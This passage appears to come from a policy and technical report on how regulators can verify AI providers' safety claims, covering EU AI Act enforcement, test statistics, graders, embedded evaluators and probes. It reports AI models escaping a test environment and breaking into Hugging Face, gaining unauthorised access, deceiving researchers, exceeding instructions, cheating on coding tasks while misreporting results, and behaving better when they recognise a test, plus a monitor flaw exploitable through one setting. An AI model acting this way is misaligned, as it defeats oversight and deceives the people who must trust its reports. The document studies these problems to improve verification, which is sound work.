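Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like but not to check the score. Suppose 30 of the invented provider's 3,000 answers did contain addresses and its scoring software missed them. A random sample of five answers would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of the 30, while a sample of 300 would have about a 96% chance. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of samples, and it probably should whenever a provider reports a perfect result.

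The chapter also requires evaluations of the mitigations themselves, which must consider "the extent to which their mitigations work as planned", whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more a provider relies on a mitigation to call its model safe, the more thoroughly the provider must test it. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model.

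No general threshold for acceptable risk exists. CSET points out that providers set their own criteria, although they must do so in advance. The AI Office can therefore check whether a provider met its own criteria, but would still have to judge whether they were strict enough.

#### When the report has to change

A provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety case no longer holds. The European Commission's examples include further training, access to new tools, a serious incident, and a discovery that casts doubt on earlier tests. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the provider must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed.

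These rules would have caught some of the failures in the Article 25 cases. The provider must also keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations and mitigations for at least ten years after release, so an investigator who arrives two years after a leak should find the original records.

#### External evaluators

Under the Code, qualified outsiders have to evaluate the model in addition to the provider's own tests, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the provider has searched and found nobody suitable. If the provider found nobody, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

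The European Commission expects evaluators to get adequate time, computing power and access, and considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Access can include the model's raw outputs and internal signals, and the version with the fewest safety measures. The provider must not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission. After the model's release, the provider must give independent evaluators free access and can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

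These terms are good, but the provider chooses the evaluators for its Model Report. It has to explain its choice, and the evaluators must not depend on it financially, but it can still prefer a team known for being easy to work with. If the AI Office appoints its own experts under Article 92, the provider can only object to them.

#### Does the Code cover home addresses?

The privacy risk in the invented provider's case probably doesn't count as systemic. Every signatory has to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Privacy appears only in a list of further examples that providers must consider. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. A chatbot that gives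 a stalker one address doesn't fit these criteria well, though an AI agent that compiled the addresses of every judge in Europe might.

The refusal would therefore remain mainly a matter for data protection authorities. They could still use the Code's list to decide which documents to request, since the questions about test methods, random samples and limitations apply equally to privacy.

### The first months of enforcement

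The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they went to providers of general-purpose models under the title "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

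The Commission hasn't published a full list of recipients. According to Euractiv, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. Those questions covered protection against model theft, access for external evaluators, how companies respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. These topics all affect how far a regulator can trust a company's evidence, but none of the reported questions covered how often a trained refusal fails.

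The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for a safety unit of 100 people in a statement that accompanied the Code.

The first hard cases came from accidents during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily,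 but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

The Commission later asked for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by 6 December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. But a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing their replies. It had therefore neither used its Article 92 power to evaluate either company's models nor published a finding. The spokesperson's statement did not cover other providers.

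Lawyers have also questioned whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. According to Stanciuc's summary of a Bloomberg report, the people Bloomberg spoke to thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The dispute matters for trained-in safeguards because a provider trains and tests them before release. Once the model is on the market, the AI Office can probably demand the earlier test records, because the provider relies on them to show that it complies, but the case is harder for a model that is never released.

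### Disclosure, audits and inspection

California relies mainly on disclosure. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't give the state a right to test the models. So if a developer writes that its refusal training works, officials can compare the claim with its earlier statements or with public incidents, but they can't rerun the developer's tests.

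Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. An auditor can find out that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. But if the developer promised only an easy test, it could pass the audit with a weak safeguard.

State inspection is already routine in banking. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank has to provide secure offices and workstations, and the inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. They can look up a figure in the bank's own records, whereas California's officials have to rely on a developer's summary. Article 92 gives the AI Office broader powers on paper, including querying and modifying the model, but so far the EU has also worked mostly with documents. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised by Uuk, complained that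 the strictest duties rest on providers' own declarations. It asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Charnock and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of employees who do comparable work. In this arrangement, which they call an *embedded assessment*, evaluators would use internal systems, read documents, and talk to staff, whereas most outside evaluators so far have only queried a model through an API.

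Two trials had already taken place. In one, in March 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so that it was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider with only API access would have been unlikely to find it.

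The second trial was less successful. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and being on site did little to make up for the access OpenAI had not granted. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

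Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has made a similar commitment. The proposal would make the arrangement continuous and have evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely make it look bad. Serious problems would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government body if nobody resolved them.

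The proposal is mainly about how companies use AI internally, but it includes checks for deception and other unwanted tendencies throughout a model's life, which would cover some trained-in properties. The same method could work for the address refusal. An embedded evaluator could ask the engineer who wrote the 3,000 requests why none of them mentioned an invented emergency, and might learn that an earlier set did and that the model failed it. A formal request for documents would uncover this only if someone knew to ask about earlier sets.

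### Objections to deeper access

Companies worry most about trade secrets. An evaluator working on site may overhear plans or learn how engineers solve problems, and could later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting access to what the assessment needs, keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, and making them wait before joining a competitor. They argue that these rules could make an evaluator less of a risk in some respects than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. Their argument is convincing for planned access, but evaluators will still know whatever they happen to overhear.

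Access also creates a security risk. If a thief copies the weights, the company can't get them back. Remote evaluators may need passwords or keys that someone could steal. Working on site, on the company's own devices, reduces that risk. The proposal also recommends logging what evaluators do, but the EU regulation lets the Commission have logging switched off. The two can be compatible if the company records who enters the room and whether any files leave it, but not which questions the evaluators ask. The regulation permits this because the Commission can disable logging only as far as the evaluation requires.

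Evaluators could also become too close to the companies they assess. A team that depends on a company's goodwill for its next assignment has a reason to soften its criticism. Few organisations have the necessary skills, so the Commission may struggle to find experts with no recent contracts in the industry. The EU rules require it to consider such contracts but don't automatically exclude anyone who has them. Cooling-off periods and control over their own reports would help evaluators stay independent. A clause that lets a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, an option Charnock and colleagues mention, would make them less independent.

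Voluntary access can also put cooperative companies at a disadvantage, because letting evaluators in carries a risk of bad publicity or lawsuits that competitors avoid by refusing. This is a good argument for making access compulsory, as Article 92 does once the Commission requests it.

Finally, assessments take staff time. Engineers have to set up accounts and answer questions, and evaluators have to put other work aside. Charnock and colleagues expect standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce the cost, and they point out that incidents are expensive too. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it had slowed model development and incurred great cost.

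The cost also depends on what the regulator asks for. For the address assistant, a data protection authority could start by requesting the 3,000 requests and answers, the scoring rules and the version number. It could then ask for a week of API access to that version with the filter off. A few officials could handle this, and the weights would not leave the company.

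## Testing behaviour and reading a clean result

Suppose the data protection authority now has the provider's 3,000 requests and answers, the scoring rules, and a week of API access with the output filter off. It can check the provider's test and run its own. How much a test without failures proves depends partly on arithmetic, but even more on how the tester planned the test and whether the assistant behaves the same way with testers as with everyone else.

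### Planning the test

The tester first defines a failure precisely enough that two people would score the same answer the same way. The provider's claim covers the current or former home address of a living private person, which leaves some cases unclear. The assistant might name the right street without the house number, or give the address of someone else with the same name. A tester who decides such cases after reading the answers will be tempted to score them generously, so the rules should be written down before the test begins.

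Then the tester needs requests, ideally ones that users really make, because a failure rate applies only to the kind of requests in the sample. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, it included requests from real use as well as attacks by human testers. It picked challenging requests, which is a good way to find faults but doesn't measure how often the model fails in daily use.

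A new assistant has no past users to sample from. The tester could instead recruit volunteers whose addresses are somewhere online, and combine their names at random with different wordings and languages. The tester would then know the correct addresses and could recognise a disclosure. Using volunteers also avoids collecting strangers' addresses, which would itself be processing their personal data. However, people who are hiding from someone are unlikely to volunteer, and their addresses may be harder or easier to extract than other people's.

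The tester also has to keep the settings fixed, including the model version, the standing instructions, web search and the output filter. Another setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so repeating a request 100 times produces more or less the same answer each time and adds almost no evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers also report the date of access, the number of queries and any cases they left out. If the provider discarded 40 requests as "invalid", the authority should read those 40 first.

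### Checking the grader

The *grader* is the person or software that decides which answers count as failures. Software that searches for a street name followed by a number is fast, but it would miss "the yellow house opposite the church on Lipowa Street". Another language model would probably catch that answer but miss others. People are the most reliable graders, and checking 3,000 answers is feasible for them, since it takes 25 hours at 30 seconds each.

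For larger tests, the tester can check how many failures an automatic grader catches by mixing in answers known to contain addresses. If the grader flags 160 out of 200 of these, it catches about 80% of failures. The planted answers should include indirect and partial disclosures, because a grader that finds every neatly written address may still miss a description such as "the yellow house".

People can misjudge a grader too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a test of whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on programming tasks. The grader had marked some solutions as cheating, and peralice at first suspected that the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it had reported. Anyone checking a grader therefore has to examine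 what the model did as well as what it said it did.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure can establish

Let *p* be the probability that a request gets an address out of the assistant. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that none of *n* requests succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 3,000, that is less than one in a trillion, so a clean result practically rules out a failure rate of 1%. For *p* = 0.01%, it is about 74%, so an assistant with that failure rate would usually pass the test.

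By convention, statisticians often rule out every value of *p* that would give the observed result a probability below 5%. The highest value that remains is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

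For 3,000 clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the disclosure rate is 0.0998%, or about 1 in 1,000. The provider claimed a rate below 1 in 1,000, which takes at least 2,995 clean tests to support, so it ran just enough. If users make 2 million such requests, the result is compatible with about 2,000 disclosures. The number could also be zero, because the calculation gives an upper limit, not an estimate.

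The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the provider's claim is true.

| Test result | Upper limit on the failure rate | Disclosures this allows in 2 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 | 0.10% | 2,000 |
| No failures in 3,000, with a grader that catches 80% of them | 0.125% | 2,500 |
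| Two failures in 3,000 | 0.21% | 4,200 |
| No failures in 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 |
| No failures in 3 million | 0.0001% | 2 |

If a grader catches only 80% of failures, a true failure rate of *p* appears as 0.8*p*. A test result that limits 0.8*p* to at most 0.1% therefore limits *p* to at most 0.125%, and the provider can no longer support its claim that the rate is at most 0.1%. To support it, the provider would need about 3,750 clean tests instead of 3,000.

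With two failures, the tester looks for the value of *p* at which the probabilities of zero, one and two failures add up to 5%. That value is about 0.21%. The best estimate of the failure rate is two in 3,000, or 0.067%, which is below the permitted 1 in 1,000. The provider might cite that figure, but a model with twice the permitted rate could have produced the same result by luck.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many trials. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million, a tester needs 3 million trials without a failure, which would take about 35 days at one request per second. A regulator may not need such a low rate for leaked addresses, but even one success in a million might be too many for requests for help with a biological weapon. Ordinary sampling soon becomes impractical for rates this low.

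### When the limit is wrong

The formula assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose the provider wrote 30 wordings and combined each with 100 names. If the assistant's response depends only on the wording, the provider has effectively run only 30 tests. The limit for 30 clean tests is 9.5%.

The names probably do matter a little. To account for correlated outcomes, survey statisticians divide the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of requests per wording and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of requests that share a wording. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 requests are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.1%.

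Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest handling such clusters by bootstrapping, which means resampling the results many times, group by group, to see how much the failure rate varies. This works well if there are some failures, but resampling 3,000 successes only produces successes, so it would make the clean result look perfect. It is better to write many more wordings before the test.

The sample also has to resemble the requests the claim is about. Suppose the provider tests only in English, but 5% of real requests are in Polish, and the assistant fails on 2% of those. The Polish requests alone would cause one disclosure in every 1,000 requests, and the test would miss it. Adding a few Polish requests doesn't help much. If 100 of the 3,000 test requests are in Polish and all 100 are clean, the limit for Polish is still about 3%.

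The calculation doesn't apply to a stalker, because he doesn't pick his wording at random. Suppose one wording in 100,000 reliably gets an address. A random test of 3,000 wordings would miss it 97% of the time, but a stalker has to find it only once. To support a claim that the assistant resists attacks, the tester should instead report who attacked it, with what methods and for how long, since the EDPB treats resistance to known attacks as evidence only about those attacks.

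### The model and the product

The invented provider's product could pass 3,000 tests with its output filter on even if the model often disclosed addresses. Suppose the filter catches 99% of the addresses the model writes. The product fails only when the filter misses one, so its failure rate is 1% of the model's. Even if the product fails in at most 0.1% of cases, the model could therefore disclose addresses in up to 10% of cases.

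According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If Fable blocked a dangerous request and Mythos answered it, the difference would come from those safeguards. For the previous version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports standard safety tests on Mythos, which gives a better view of the trained behaviour because its safeguards are more permissive.

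Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 contains a result similar to the home-address case. In conversations of several turns, the model did worse than its predecessor on tracking and surveillance. Its results on single requests also fell slightly, but mainly for illegal substances, so a provider that tested only single requests could easily have missed the surveillance problem. Anthropic also tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production.

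Testing with the filter on is still useful. If people can reach the assistant only through the provider's website, the risk to someone whose address it might reveal depends on how often the product fails with the filter on.

### Having someone else repeat the test

An outside tester can rerun the provider's 3,000 requests to check whether the provider reported the results honestly. The tester has to draw a fresh sample from the same population to check whether the assistant handles new requests equally well. If 3,000 fresh requests also produce no failures and both samples are sound, the authority can combine them and lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.05%.

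Repetition also protects against selective reporting. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a set of 3,000 requests has about a 5% chance of being clean. A provider that runs 20 sets has about a 64% chance of getting at least one clean set, and it could report only that one. This can happen without dishonesty, since engineers may keep revising a test they consider faulty until the assistant passes.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose rules for a trial of evidence from inside models, but most would also help with ordinary tests. A body independent of the provider sets minimum thresholds before the evaluation. The parties agree on a computing budget in advance, so the verifier can't keep searching until something fails. The verifier publishes a report whether or not it reproduces the provider's result.

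### Models that recognise a test

A good sample doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. The term doesn't imply consciousness. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that the test situation has become one of the inputs that affect behaviour, much like the wording of a request.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. It used 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether its purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

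They then calculated how often a model gave a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

These figures don't show that the models behave differently in tests. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can answer the question correctly may never raise it unprompted. They treat their method as an upper bound on awareness if the models answer honestly, but nobody has tested whether they do. Their records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's traffic. The results also depended on which model had written the responses in those records, and every model that judged them found Claude's more like real use.

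Counting how often models mention a test has the opposite weakness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues report that models which don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, although their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of them. They also cite an increase in such mentions from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which does write out its reasoning. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a well-known programming test, 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, and under 1% of real conversations.

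#### When test results and real use diverge

For a regulator, the important quantity is the difference between the failure rate in tests and the failure rate in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example in which a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it does so less than 10% of the time in use. If the test setting suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%, which is above the claimed limit even though the model passed the test.

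More tests of the same kind can't reveal the gap, because they only measure the 5% more precisely. Reporting one average over a mix of test-like and realistic requests doesn't help either. If the mix is even, a model that fails half the time on both kinds has the same average as one that never fails on test-like requests and always fails on realistic ones.

The tester has to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use as a separate step. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend presenting the same task in its test form and in a form that resembles real use, and asking people who don't know which is which to tell them apart. The tester can then remove features that might reveal the test, one at a time, and see whether the behaviour changes. If nobody can construct a realistic version of the task, Vishwarupe and colleagues would treat the claim about real use as undetermined.

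It would be fairly easy to check whether an assistant refuses to give out home addresses only because it recognises a test. "Provide the home address of the following individual" sounds like a test, whereas real users misspell names, explain that they want to send flowers, and ask about something else first. If the assistant refuses both kinds of request equally often, it probably isn't refusing because it recognises the test. It is much harder to imitate real use convincingly when testing whether a model would sabotage its own developer.

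### The OpenAI and Apollo study

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published the best-known experiment on this problem. They tested whether training could stop models from scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, they considered current models incapable of full-blown schemes, so they measured covert actions such as lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules and deliberately underperforming in tests.

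Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to think about a written set of rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert actions and required the models to be open about what they were doing. The researchers then tested them in 26 setups covering more than 180 environments, well beyond the situations in the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

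The models often speculated in their written reasoning that they were in a test, and the training made such remarks more explicit. The researchers therefore altered the reasoning, and covert actions became more frequent when they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer when they added them. A regulator who saw only the earlier numbers would not know this and would conclude that the training had removed about 97% of the problem.

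So awareness of the test caused at least some of the good behaviour. It is unclear how much of that behaviour would persist in ordinary use. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Find Scheming Across Leading AI Models* reports that in scenarios meant to resemble real ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception by a factor of only about two, compared with about 30 in the controlled tests. Halving the rate is still worthwhile, but a provider that put the factor of 30 in its file would badly mislead the authority.

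Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the study shows the training reduced covert actions under test conditions, but can't establish an equally large reduction in ordinary use, because awareness of being tested accounts for part of the effect. They add that deleting a model's thoughts about testing doesn't reproduce ordinary use, which differs in many other ways. The higher rate of covert actions without those thoughts is therefore a warning, not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

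The researchers also gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical GPT-5 and then applied the safety training. They no longer observed sabotage after the training, but it came back when they used adversarial prompts. In another experiment, they trained a safety-trained model further for performance alone, and its deceptive actions increased again.

Later evidence makes the link between awareness and good behaviour less clear. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of being in an alignment test in 14% of samples. Overall, it deceived less when it mentioned the test, but this was because some environments produced both more awareness and less deception than others. Within a single environment, Apollo found no consistent relationship, and it stopped treating the overall correlation as clear evidence that awareness made GPT-5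 behave better. It still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than in use. This correlation is weaker evidence than the earlier experiment, in which researchers changed the model's reasoning and observed the effect.

### What newer system cards report

Developers now publish figures on models' awareness of being tested, but these are hard to use to correct the test results. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for looking inside the model reviewed transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for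 Opus 5.

cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This is a serious gap. If awareness influenced a choice in 43% of the transcripts, a reader needs to know whether the model became more honest, more cautious, or simply more inclined to remark that the scenario looked artificial.

An informal experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat on a task, and it cheated 34% of the time. When peralice added a line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single environment for this comparison, and calls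 the results very tentative. Still, a regulator could easily copy the method by adding a similar line to half of the requests in a test and comparing the two halves.

OpenAI uses a broader term, *metagaming*, for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the task. A model is metagaming if it thinks about how someone will grade its answer, whether or not it suspects a safety test. OpenAI does not consider this harmful in itself, but points out that a model has to do it to get around monitoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* compared versions of o3 from successive stages of training and found that such reasoning increased.

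*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also compares how often models recognise that someone is checking their preferences and then choose against the grader's stated wishes. The o3 versions rarely did this. The newer GPT-5.5 did it markedly more often, but only when the user's message contained the information about the grader.

OpenAI has also become more explicit about what a clean result means. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on awareness and the limits of monitoring.

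After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The drop is almost certainly a real improvement on that test, but how low a failure rate it establishes for Astra depends on the number of independent cases. With 95% confidence, no failures in 50 cases would put the true rate below 5.8%, and no failures in 1,000 would put it below 0.3%. A regulator would also have to confirm that both models ran without the safeguards.

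### GPT-6.1 Astra

Awareness doesn't make tests useless, because models still fail them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also willing to exceed its original instructions without checking back. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers during internal testing, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

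OpenAI had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help, so it had a strong commercial reason to release the model. The test results were evidently bad enough to outweigh that reason.

A failed test is also easier to interpret than a passed one. If a model deceives its testers, it is capable of deceiving people, at least under those conditions, however the test cases were sampled. It could still deceive less often in use than in the test, since, as Li and colleagues mention, a model may behave badly because it recognises a simulation in which nobody gets hurt. But a company that has seen the deception can hardly keep claiming that the model doesn't deceive.

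The case shows that the tests can catch an unsafe model, but not how many unsafe models they would miss. Researchers can estimate that by deliberately training faults into a model and seeing whether testers who don't know about them find them.

### Can behavioural tests verify that something is absent?

According to Seth and Sankarapu, no amount of behavioural testing can establish that a model is free of hidden objectives, a tendency to deceive strategically, or early signs of escaping human control. They argue that laws and other governance instruments increasingly call for evidence of such properties, but that behavioural tests show only what a model does under test. A model that hides an objective during the test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so the record can't establish that the objective is absent.

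The last step is correct if the model hides its objective perfectly, so the argument depends on how well models can hide. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with such an objective would always pass the test, the chance is still 10% after a pass. But if it would fail 80% of the time, a pass reduces the chance to about 2%.

Models can't yet hide bad behaviour from tests perfectly. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, and Fable 5.2 still cheated 7% of the time when told in the prompt that it was taking a benchmark. These cases offer limited reassurance because testers only know about the models they caught. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a model with a hidden objective would pass, and without one a regulator can't calculate how much a clean result should count. Seth and Sankarapu are therefore right that a clean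 record doesn't verify the absence of a hidden objective, though it can be some evidence of it.

Their claim about what the law demands is weaker. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, but checked only four against the primary text and used secondary sources for the rest. They acknowledge that California's SB 53 explicitly requires developers to publish a report on their assessment of catastrophic risks and to report incidents, but infer that the report is meaningless unless developers can establish that dangerous properties are absent. That goes further than the statute. A developer can usefully report that it looked for hidden objectives, how it looked, and how uncertain it remains. Article 55 of the AI Act likewise doesn't require providers to prove that a risk does not exist.

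Seth and Sankarapu also concede that behavioural evidence is sufficient to establish limits on bias, robustness under specified conditions, and that a model has a certain ability. They praise Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a governance questionnaire, because its claims are mostly of this kind. The invented provider's rate claim is too, since a tester can directly observe what the assistant does with a defined set of requests.

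Aviation and medicine also rely on tests and probabilities without proving that failure is impossible. Seth and Sankarapu argue that these fields are different because engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. Language models have no such limits. Perhaps more importantly, a language model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which an aircraft part cannot do.

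The best reply is that the law requires sufficient evidence, not certainty. In C-340/21, the CJEU did not expect controllers to eliminate the risk of a breach. Seth and Sankarapu accept that regulators in other fields rely on documented risk management, testing and incident reports because absolute verification is unattainable. On this view, part of the gap they describe is deliberate. They answer that, for the most serious risks, the laws' wording implies more assurance than these procedures can provide.

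The reply succeeds for the address refusal, because an authority can decide whether the measures were appropriate without knowing that the assistant will never fail. It can take a limit of 0.1%, account for the output filter, and consider how much harm each disclosure could do.

The reply works less well for hidden objectives. To call evidence sufficient, an authority needs at least a rough idea of how likely it is to be wrong, and clean tests don't provide one if the model may be hiding something. The authority can still accept thorough tests as evidence that the provider took care. But it should not accept the claim "the model has no hidden objectives" based on those tests. It could instead ask the provider to state which behaviours it looked for and under what conditions it found none.

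Seth and Sankarapu list developments that would change their minds if they happened within two or three years. One is that evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone. That would be a fair test of their position, especially if other people had planted the objectives and counted the ones evaluators missed. Another is that oversight bodies routinely accept documented procedures as sufficient support for absence claims. That would be a poor reason to change their minds, because it would show what regulators accept, not whether the models are free of hidden objectives.

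## Examining the model's internals

A model with a hidden objective can give the same answers on tests as a model without one, but the two may compute those answers differently. An evaluator who has the weights can look for that difference.

When a model processes a request, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. These numbers, called *activations*, change with every input, unlike the weights. An evaluator with access to both can record the activations, change them partway through processing, and compare the model's internals with those of an earlier version.

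Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models' activations showed a tendency to refuse that dropped sharply during the reasoning, before the answer began, so nobody could have seen the drop from the answer. If the invented provider's assistant gave out an address, a similar analysis might show whether it had failed to recognise the request as dangerous or had recognised the danger and answered anyway, two faults that probably need different repairs.

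### Training a linear probe

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Suppose an authority wants to know whether the assistant distinguishes requests for private addresses from harmless ones. An evaluator writes 1,000 requests of each kind, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one layer when the model reaches the last token. Software then looks for a weighted sum of those numbers that is high for private addresses and low for the rest:

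score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The *h* values are the activations, and the software adjusts only the *w* values and *b*. The model's own weights don't change.

If the layer has 4,000 activations, the probe has 4,001 adjustable values, which is almost always enough to sort 1,600 training examples perfectly, even with random labels. The evaluator therefore holds the other 400 requests out of training and measures accuracy on those. They should include new wordings and languages, since otherwise the probe may only have learned to spot a phrase. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also recommends comparing the probe with one trained on random labels. If both do about equally well, the probe's accuracy is no evidence about the model.

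A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, the middle layers gave the best predictions.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have found something else that is correlated with the property. If every dangerous request names a person and no harmless one does, a probe meant to detect dangerous requests may be detecting names.

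### Testing for a cause

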